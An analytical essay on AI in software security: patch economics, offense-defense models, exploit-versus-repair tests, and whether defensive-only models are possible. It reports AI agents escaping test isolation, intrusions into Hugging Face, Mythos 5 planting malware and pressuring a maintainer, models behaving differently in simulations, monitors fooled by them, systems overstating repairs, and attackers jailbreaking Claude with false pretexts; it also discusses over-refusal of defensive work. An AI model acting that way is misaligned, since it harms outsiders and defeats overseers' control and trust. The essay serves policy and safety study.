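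If attackers have a chance *q* of finding the flaw each year, their chance of finding it within five years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^5. The value of finding and fixing it now is that chance times $1 million, minus $300,000.

| Yearly chance that attackers find the flaw | Chance over five years | Value of finding and fixing it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | −$251,000 |
| 5.7% | 25% | −$46,000 |
| 15% | 56% | +$256,000 |
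| 20% | 67% | +$372,000 |
| 50% | 97% | +$669,000 |

The fix breaks even if the yearly chance of attackers finding the flaw themselves is 6.9%. If owners installed the patch fast enough to cut the damage after publication from $300,000 to $100,000, it would break even at 2.6%. The dollar amounts are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the search and the patch. But any version of it would depend on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves and how much harm they can do once the patch is public.

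Developers can entirely avoid the damage that follows publication if they find a flaw before the code reaches users. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, three of which had been in the code for only days when Google fixed them. Repairs like these are probably worthwhile even when an attacker was unlikely to find the flaw.

### What AI does to that chance

AI probably raises the chance of rediscovery, because attackers and defenders can now search the same code with the same or similar models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of the company's totals fell in November partly because many reported findings duplicated its other findings. This evidence is limited because one company was running related models in a single program.

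GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during OpenAI's safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before a 2026 hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the patch. If OpenAI is right, several teams had probably built their attacks on the same flaw. That would be far more overlap than either 2017 estimate implies, though people competing for a prize on one browser are more likely than most to find the same flaw.

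Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

But different searches still find different bugs. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said the engineers found flaws that several audits and an extensive AI bug-hunting campaign had missed. Another had already received many reports from AI audits, and the program still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Two groups with similar models may get quite different results if one has better instructions, more computing time or experts who know where to look.

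Even partial overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find weakens Rescorla's objection. He was concerned with the total supply of flaws, but the flaws that matter most are the ones current attackers can find. If attackers depend on widely available models, defenders who search with those models first will remove many of the flaws that attackers would have used. A training moratorium could make this easier, because new models would no longer expose more flaws every few months. Better scaffolds and post-training would still expose some, so defenders would have to keep searching.

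### How a patch reveals the flaw

A patch shows attackers where to look. The server's patch only adds a length check, so an attacker who compares the two versions can see at once what kind of message to send to a server still running the old one.

David Brumley and colleagues automated this for compiled programs in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008). Their method compares the old and new versions to find checks that the patch added. It then works out the conditions an input must meet to reach a new check and fail it, and uses a solver to find such an input. That input will often trigger the flaw in the old version. The group produced exploits for five Microsoft programs this way, generally within minutes, though some only crashed the program.

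Brumley's group suggested that software makers could send out encrypted patches and release the key to everyone at once. This cannot help open-source projects, which develop their patches in public. Their maintainers can at best publish a change without mentioning that it concerns security, and even this can fail. The news site Techzine reports that the Linux kernel's security team quietly patched a flaw called Copy Fail before anyone had told the mailing list that Linux distributors use to prepare their own updates. The discoverer of another flaw, Dirty Frag, had to publish early because a third party had already worked it out.

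Language models can read a patch much as an experienced programmer would, and they are not limited to flaws that a solver can express as equations. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before a fix existed. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations, and those attackers likely also built their exploits with language models. In one case they gained control of an organization's whole network within minutes.

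In November 2026, Google's threat analysts reported finding a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server, connected to several frontier and locally hosted models. It compared versions of popular web applications from before and after each patch announcement to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it, all without human involvement. As of their previous report, two months earlier, the analysts had seen no fully autonomous system of this kind in real attacks.

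The same server held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a note in Russian described the system as a pilot. The server also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and planting backdoors, so the stolen data does not prove that exploit_agent's own exploits worked. Google's analysts add that AI attack frameworks currently leave conspicuous traces, and that many supposed exploits written by language models do not work. Still, the operator apparently built exploit_agent as a scaffold around existing models, so a moratorium on large training runs would not have prevented it.

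Data on real attacks also suggest a shift toward N-days. Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11, which implies that exploited N-days rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6. The analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to search for unknown flaws. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many attackers used AI.

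Most patches lead to no known attack. Google had observed attackers exploiting only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. The rate may be higher for flaws that AI finds, because half of them let an attacker run commands on the target, compared with 26% of other flaws. But the overall rate is low enough that the damage Rescorla describes after publication comes from a small minority of patches, and owners who could identify that minority would know which patches to install first.

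### The exposure window

For a vulnerability that attackers do exploit, the danger to a particular owner depends on how long a usable exploit exists before the owner installs the fix:

exposure window = installation time − exploit time

Both times run from the day of disclosure. A negative result means that the owner installed the patch before attackers were ready.

A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software shows how much defensive AI depends on owners installing fixes quickly. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found the flaw, which became public in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within seven. Suppose the first attack came on day 4. An owner who took 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reports, would have been exposed to attack for 39 days, while one who patched on day 2 would have been protected two days before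 the first attack.

If attackers use a system like exploit_agent and have a working exploit on day 1, the slow owner's window grows only from 39 days to 42. The fast owner, who would have patched two days before the exploit existed, is instead exposed for one day. Faster exploit-writing therefore does most harm to owners who used to patch in time, and they can respond only by installing within hours, which leaves little time for testing. The slow owner has far more to gain from faster installation. Installing the patch in 20 days would cut the 42-day window to 19, even against faster attackers.

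If attackers start using a zero-day five days before disclosure, the exploit time is −5, and an owner who installs the patch on day 43 has been exposed for 48 days. Bug-finding systems help most directly here, because defenders can shorten the exposure by finding the flaw sooner. For an N-day, better discovery no longer helps, and the owner needs a patch that installs quickly without breaking anything.

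Some owners cannot install fixes quickly. A hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve an update to a medical device, and a factory may be able to restart its control systems only during planned maintenance. Anthropic advises network operators to test and install patches faster, and also to use protections that work without the patch, such as secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. When an update has to wait months, these protections matter more than how quickly AI finds new flaws.

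## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An exemption for cyber systems would help attackers as well as defenders, so whether software became safer would depend on which side gained more. In theory, the answer depends on the circumstances, and there is still little evidence from experiments and real intrusions.

### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study how the balance between offense and defense changes as both sides invest more. In their model of zero-days, a program contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and defenders fix everything they find. As long as neither side's total exceeds N, attackers can expect to hold this many zero-days:

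zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides always find equal numbers of them. The middle column of the table follows the formula. In the last column, defenders instead fix only 12% of the flaws they find. By November, open-source maintainers had patched that share of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days if defenders fix all their finds | Zero-days if defenders fix 12% |
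|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 21 | 29 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 70 | 21 | 64 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

In the middle column, more searching helps attackers at first. When each side has found only a few flaws, the flaws are mostly different, so nearly everything the attackers find still works. Past the halfway point, defenders have fixed so much that most of the flaws attackers find are useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive scaling, and find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An army that fortifies half its border gains little because the invaders go around, but it gains much more from fortifying the other half.

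In the last column, attackers keep gaining. If defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find, the attackers' total peaks when each side has found N/(2*f*) flaws, and the program contains that many only if *f* is at least one-half. So in this version of the model, better search tools for everyone can favor defenders only where they fix more than half of what they find. Mozilla meets that condition, having fixed the 271 vulnerabilities it found in Firefox, but many volunteer projects do not.

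Even defenders who fix every flaw they find may have found far fewer than half of all flaws. If both sides search at random, the share of attackers' flaws that defenders have also found should equal the share of all flaws that defenders have found. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an older estimate by the security researcher Katie Moussouris that this overlap was 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. By that reasoning, defenders had found less than a tenth of the flaws, and an equal improvement in tools would have helped attackers more. The article nevertheless favors paying for better bug-finding tools, on the grounds that they would shrink attackers' stockpiles much faster than rewards for individual bugs would.

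AI could change how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered whether automated bug-finding would favor attackers or defenders and called the short-term effect ambiguous. Highly optimized tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favor defenders because they can fix the flaws both sides find. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively in the long run if defenders' tools can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones.

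### Early access and the single open flaw

Defenders control the code and can search it before anyone else can run it, an advantage the formula leaves out. Testing before release avoids the harm that a published patch can do and reduces the rate at which new flaws arrive, which the model assumes to be zero.

Testing before release gives defenders an advantage only in new code, and much of the software that attackers target is old. The advantage also lasts only as long as attackers' tools stay close in capability to those the developer used. A program that passed every test in 2026 may still be in use in 2032, when attackers could have much stronger models. A training moratorium would narrow that gap, so careful testing before release would protect a program for longer.

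Attackers have the opposite advantage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that lag in security, restates the common argument that an attacker can use any flaw the defender hasn't found and fixed, while the defender has to look for all of them. In the 100-flaw example, defenders who have fixed 90 flaws leave ten, but these are hard to find. If defenders have fixed 50, an attacker searching at random has to find two flaws to expect one that still works. That rises to ten flaws when defenders have fixed 90, and to all 100 when they have fixed 99. Each late repair therefore adds much more to the attacker's search than an early one.

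One flaw is also rarely enough for a serious intrusion, as the layers of protection around Chrome's V8 engine illustrate. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that the attacker needs only one route to succeed, but every step on that route has to work. Suppose a company's network offers 20 independent routes of three steps each. If each step works 30% of the time, a route succeeds 2.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.027)^20, or 42%. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the chance of a breach rises to 93%. Adding a fourth step to every route lowers it to 72%, and also closing half the routes lowers it to 48%. The company can reduce its risk this way without finding every flaw, but in this example even both changes together leave the risk slightly above the original 42%.

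Jason Healey argues in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (2021) that attackers have had the overall advantage on the internet for decades, and that only innovations that work at scale across the whole internet could reverse this. Of the uses of bug-finding AI, repairing a component that millions of systems share comes closest to such an innovation, provided that those systems' owners install the repair.

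### A test on unpublished flaws

The theory assumes that defenders can fix what they find, but current models may be better at attack than at repair. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested this in October on flaws with no public advisory or fix, so that a model could not look up the answer.

The researchers prepared five software environments, each with a target program and its own tests. Four involved flaws they had investigated, including some that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched. They made the fifth by altering a protocol. An AI system had up to three hours either to write an exploit for the flaw or to patch it. Software graded the result from 0 to 1, often giving partial credit. A patch also had to keep the program working. Seven systems, most of them general models in ordinary coding scaffolds, produced complete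 pairs of exploit and patch results.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher than exploit scores in two environments and lower in three, with an average gap of 0.164 in favor of attack. That average means little by itself. The two tasks had different success criteria, so half credit for an exploit and half credit for a patch do not represent equal skill. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, which makes the five environments a poor sample of software in general. Repair scores were higher in both of the separate environments that tested weaknesses in cryptography.

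In environments C and D0, no system earned any credit for a patch, although some made progress on an exploit. These zero patch scores are more informative because interpreting them does not require comparing the two scales.

The systems also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 on attack and 0.217 on repair, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.133 and 0.233. Systems that scored higher on repair than on attack mostly did so because they were weak at attack rather than strong at repair. The best repair score, 0.315, came from the open-weight model GLM-5.3, which was also nearly as good at attack as Opus 5. OpenAI's filters might have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's attack score, but a system the group accessed through OpenAI's program for security work had the same attack score.

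Heldt and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 209 memory-safety flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the observable signs of the flaw, so many were probably closer to a proof of concept than to a full exploit. In the same scaffold as GPT-5.5, the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, so the newer model completed 40 more attacks but only three more repairs.

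If that pattern held generally, progress in general models would help attackers more than defenders. That would support halting large training runs and exempting training on repair, the skill that improved less. But two models are too few to establish the pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex was built for programming, which may explain why it was already good at patching.

### Patches under repeated attack

A patch that stops the original exploit can leave the code vulnerable to others. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals in which a defending system was testing a patch that already stopped the original exploit. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit worked on the same code. Some of the intervals involved unfinished patches that the system might still have improved. Many also came from the same sessions, so they amount to fewer than 524 independent trials.

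The group also had systems take turns, with the attacker able to read each patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the source code, but it also won if the patch broke the program or failed to compile. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail, so it is unclear how many patches the attacker got around. In one of the five, a test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the patch and found another way in.

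The defending systems often overstated how complete their repairs were. In 12 nonpublic repair runs with known scores, a system reported a complete repair, but in nine of them it had earned less than full credit. More specific instructions, with hints about the flaw's location, raised repair scores in three of the five environments.

### Attacks with AI in 2025 and 2026

Experiments measure what models can do, while misuse cases give some idea of which tools attackers choose. In deciding whether to grant an exemption from the moratorium, it matters whether the attackers used a specialized model, a scaffold around a general model or ordinary hacking tools. Rules on AI training would not affect attackers who used only ordinary tools.

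Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a single campaign. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and some data theft.

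The group used a scaffold that divided each operation into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude, a general model. The copies did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source security testing programs. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses, so a rule that depended on the user's stated purpose would not have stopped them.

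Claude's mistakes slowed the campaign. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. This has probably become less of an obstacle as models have improved. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

In an earlier case, which Anthropic identified in June 2025, the attackers also used Claude, a general model, as an assistant, but people directed the operation throughout. The exploit_agent framework that Google found in November 2026 was again a scaffold connected to several existing models. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google's analysts see state-backed and criminal groups adopting multi-agent frameworks to speed up their intrusions.

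None of these accounts describes a model that the attackers had specially trained for hacking. They may not have needed one, since general models were improving quickly and a scaffold is cheaper to build. But companies mostly see misuse of their own products, so an attacker who fine-tuned an open-weight model on private hardware would be much harder for them to notice. Google learned of exploit_agent only because its operator had left a server exposed.

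A moratorium that began just before these attacks would not have prevented them, but it would have limited how much later attacks improved. Refusing an exemption for specialized training might add little to that limit, at least while attackers rely on scaffolds. Anthropic could ban the accounts behind the espionage campaign within days, but no company can cut off someone running an open-weight model. By late 2026, such models could write working exploits for many known flaws.

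### Intrusions that nobody ordered

AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026 without any attacker directing them. The most serious case began while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark by Wang and colleagues. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left off many of the safeguards it applies to public products. The agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and searched for the benchmark's answers.

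In July, AI agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data and credentials for its internal systems. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or custom

 data. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part.

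The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the answer they needed to pass but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI attributes their persistence partly to impossible or nearly impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

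The warning signs came much earlier. Agents had found unauthorized ways onto the internet during training runs in May and June, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognize its significance. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities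 to pressure a maintainer to accept it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, so no agent escaped from the test environment. This setup was common in evaluations, and AISI used it to measure what the models could do at their most capable. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were adequate.

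Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorized actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs (3%). These rates apply only to one challenge under unusual conditions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

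Anthropic has disclosed four more incidents in which its models reached real systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet although the instructions said otherwise. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The fourth, from January 2026, was in records the search had missed. The AI Incident Database also lists an August report that a Meta model exploited a flaw in a real company's service during a similar test.

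### Testing as a source of risk

The tests in these incidents were dangerous because they involved capable agents that had an attack to carry out, fewer safeguards than usual and some path to the outside world. Specialization was not the cause, since the models were mainly general ones. A small model like Cisco's Antares, which can only search and read files, would pose much less risk in the same test.

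An exemption for training on exploits would nevertheless increase this kind of risk. A developer has to let a model attack practice targets many thousands of times to reward it for working exploits, and any attempt could reach a real system if the isolation fails. OpenAI's agents learned to get around their restrictions during training, before the July evaluation began. OpenAI's investigators found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over one training run, and that the training reinforced them.

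MIRI's draft treaty would cover only part of this risk, because its inspections and computation limits apply to training and not to tests of a finished model. AISI's evaluation would therefore have needed no approval. The tests governments use to learn how dangerous a model is can themselves cause harm, so a treaty that simply encouraged more of them would add to the risk. The draft's exemption for safety evaluations might have that effect.

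Banning such tests would be a poor answer, because developers and governments would know less about models already in use. Better isolation is the obvious alternative, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents in its partner's tests. But isolation alone may not be enough, because the agents in the OpenAI case found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

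Monitoring during the test would also help. OpenAI calculates that its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But similar monitors missed the malicious software package when Anthropic tried them on the record of that incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened did better.

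Evaluators can also simulate the entire test, so that nothing a model does affects the outside world. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test, in which another language model simulates the internet. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI found that it made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The method is much safer, but it may not predict how a model behaves on real systems. When Anthropic recreated its worst incident in a simulation, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

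There is therefore a strong case for making an exemption's conditions cover testing as well as training. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. OpenAI requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Without such conditions, governments would have to trust each developer to adopt these precautions voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all tightened theirs only after their agents had reached real systems.

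## Whether a model can be built only for defense

Most of the agents in those incidents were general models with strong attack skills. Governments could avoid much of the argument over an exemption if developers could build a model that helps defenders and is nearly useless to attackers. A developer could train it only to find or fix bugs, limit its tools, teach it to refuse attack requests, or remove what it knows about exploits. Another proposal is to train an attacking model in isolation and pass only its findings to a defensive one.

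An exemption could rely on one of these methods only if inspectors could verify it. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the training code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP and could presumably test the finished model.

### Training only on locating or repairing bugs

In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses which results earn a reward. The developer can reward a model that locates bugs for naming the right files, as in the training of Cisco's Antares, or a model that repairs bugs for writing a patch that stops the crash and passes the project's tests. If no reward or worked example involves an exploit, the model gets no direct practice at attack.

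A defensive model's attack skill seems to depend mostly on the model the developer started from. Antares began as a small general model and is probably a weak attacker, although it can help a stronger attacker find vulnerabilities. Among larger models, Claude Opus 5 can write full exploits even though Anthropic avoided training it directly on offensive tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, did nearly as well at attack as at repair in Heldt and colleagues' comparison.

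Testing a patch usually requires a proof of concept (PoC), which further complicates repair training. If the model writes the PoC itself, the training rewards it for triggering flaws. A developer could instead have a fuzzer supply the crashes, so that the model only reads crash reports and writes patches. That would work only for bugs that fuzzers can reach. In the AI Cyber Challenge, fuzzers could reach most of the C bugs but few of the Java bugs.

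Inspectors could check the training objective fairly directly by reading the code that calculates the reward, which is usually short, and by searching the training data for exploits. However, repair training and exploit training use nearly the same setup: a vulnerable program, an input that triggers the flaw, and software that checks the outcome. A developer could switch from one to the other by replacing the checking software, so inspectors would have to confirm that the code they read is the code that ran.

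Tests of the finished model would be harder to interpret. Inspectors could compare its exploit scores before and after training, but a short test can understate a model's skill, as ExploitBench's standard limit on turns seems to have done for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Nobody would inspect a model like Antares, because its training very probably used less than 10^22 FLOP.

### Limiting a system's tools

The scaffold around a model determines what the model can do. Antares can search and read files, but its scaffold does not let it change them or connect to other machines. A system restricted in this way cannot attack anything by itself, even if the model has the necessary skills. This would help prevent intrusions that nobody ordered, since the agents behind them all needed some way to reach outside systems.

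Less drastic limits are also possible. OpenAI advises its security customers to isolate its models from production systems and the open internet, and to specify which systems and actions are authorized. It also encourages them to have risky actions reviewed before they run.

Tool limits do much less to stop a person who wants to attack. A model without network access can still write an exploit as text, which the person can run elsewhere. The limits are also part of the scaffold, not the model's parameters, so anyone with the parameters can connect other tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, the developer documentation for GPT-5.6-Cyber, lists a shell for running commands, a patching tool, web search and computer control among the supported tools. The same model with only file search would be a much safer product.

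A model that cannot run programs would be less useful for defense because it cannot confirm a flaw or test a patch. Its unconfirmed reports would add to the load on maintainers, who already receive more reports than they can handle. A compromise is to let the model run a copy of the program in a sealed environment, but this would allow it to develop exploits as well as test patches.

Inspectors could verify tool limits in a hosted service by examining its configuration and logs. They would learn little from the training run, because the training code would show which tools the model practiced with, but capable models adapt to new ones. GPT-5.5 matched Antares on Cisco's benchmark, although only Antares had trained on the benchmark's 15-command procedure. An exemption based on tool limits would therefore have to regulate how companies deploy a system as well as how they train it.

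### Refusals and GPT-5.6-Cyber

A developer can also leave the attack skill in place and train the model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of such refusals. Companies often add separate filters that screen requests and answers.

GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August 2026, is an unusually clear example of how much skill a model's refusals can hide. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.6 Sol to perform better on specialized tasks, such as finding zero-days and chaining exploits, and to refuse fewer requests that either attackers or defenders might make. OpenAI compared the two models on five tests.

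| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Answers requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits | 1.5% (2.0% without filters) | 95.0% |
| Turns known flaws into exploits (ExploitGym) | Lower | Higher |
| Finds new flaws, demonstrates their worst effect and judges their severity | Lower | Higher |
| Finds flaws in an open-ended search and reports them | Higher | Lower |
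| Exploits V8 flaws within 300 turns (ExploitBench) | Higher | Lower |

The large difference in the first row comes mainly from refusals, because the test measures how often a model responds to a request. Sol answered only 2.0% of requests even after OpenAI had removed the filters around it, so its training alone was enough to make it refuse nearly everything. Saebo and colleagues attributed almost all refusals to filters, which is compatible with this result because a filter that acts first hides how the model would have responded.

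Sol had the skill to attack, since it beat the specialized model on ExploitBench. A rule that classified models as defensive because they refuse requests would still have classified Sol as defensive.

The security training raised some skills, as the results on ExploitGym and the severity test show. The lower score on open-ended discovery is weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber is worse at finding bugs, because the score also depends on the written report. OpenAI thinks the model lost points because its reports were shorter and less detailed. The company judged the gains too small to move the model into a higher risk category than Sol.

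Training a model on security work does not automatically stop it from refusing requests. The previous specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and researchers complained about its refusals. OpenAI then trained the next model to refuse less.

Inspectors could find the refusal examples in the training data and test the finished model, but they could try only a small sample of the ways to phrase a request. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers keep finding new phrasings that get past safety training, and that they can build an attack from steps that each look harmless. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used both methods on Claude.

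### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released the next specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarizes the results OpenAI announced. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 in the same scaffold. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

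OpenAI rates the new model's cyber capabilities as Critical, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

The base model, rather than specialization, probably took GPT-6 Cyber over that threshold. OpenAI made it from its general model GPT-6 Astra, which had already reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Sol is an older general model, so the Linux comparison combines the effect of a better base model with the effect of security training. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with Astra would separate the two. If the base model accounts for most of the gain, a halt to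 large training runs would have prevented most of it, even with an exemption for security post-training.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while "staying within the scope that researchers set". The model is meant to attack only what it is authorized to, so it can still write exploits for defenders. This has clear benefits. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high in severity, and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought.

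Inspectors would struggle to verify that a model respects authorization, because the same command can be legitimate on one server and a crime on another. They could test the model in simulations, but models sometimes recognize a simulation and act differently. OpenAI does not seem to rely on this training alone. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company at first restricted its new cybersecurity model to a few approved customers because of concerns about misuse.

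### What refusals cost defenders

By August 2026, many defenders were encountering high refusal rates in frontier models, according to Axios. Promptfoo's *Defensive Refusal Bias* summarizes research in which earlier models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) refused authorized defensive work when the request contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell". Investigators can hardly describe a break-in without such words.

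During the intrusion at Hugging Face, the refusals that Saebo and colleagues describe forced the defenders to switch to open-weight models. They did not stop the attacking agents, which OpenAI was testing without many of its usual safeguards. A company without the staff or hardware to run its own models would have had fewer options.

A model's refusal can also reveal where a flaw might be. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes "guardrail-based vulnerability discovery", in which defenders treat a triggered safeguard as a sign of a possible problem. Suppose a programmer submits 200 functions for review and gets a refusal for only one. The programmer would have good reason to examine that function closely. If the code is public, an attacker could get the same hint.

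The hint becomes more useful to attackers as refusals become more accurate. Five of the models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every request for a PoC, so an attacker could not use a refusal to judge how dangerous a flaw was. A system that refused only the dangerous PoCs would help defenders much more, but attackers could use its refusals to learn which flaws to work on.

### Judging a request by its content

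A model can refuse less crudely by judging what a request would accomplish and ignoring the user's stated reason. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) presents such a method, developed with security practitioners and partly funded by the UK AI Security Institute. The paper illustrates the need for it with a request to search a company's cloud storage for files whose names suggest passwords, download them and delete the logs. Three frontier models refused this request with one introduction and carried it out with another.

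The framework rates each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer contains |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often ordinary defenders make such a request |

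For example, a model that checks a private codebase for syntax errors contributes almost nothing to an attack. It contributes a little if it looks for common vulnerabilities, and a meaningful part if it also writes exploits for them. If the user then asks it to find targets online and run the exploits against them, the model would be doing nearly the whole attack.

Linder and colleagues leave it to each organization to turn the ratings into a policy. Their strictest example allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Other examples use all five dimensions.

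This could help with cases that a single risk scale handles badly. For a flaw that lets a server run visitors' text as a command, Saebo and colleagues put even a minimal proof of concept at their highest risk level. Linder's group would also consider that writing one takes little expertise, so refusing to provide it does little to hinder an attacker, while it may be the only direct way to test a patch. A company could reasonably allow such a proof of concept.

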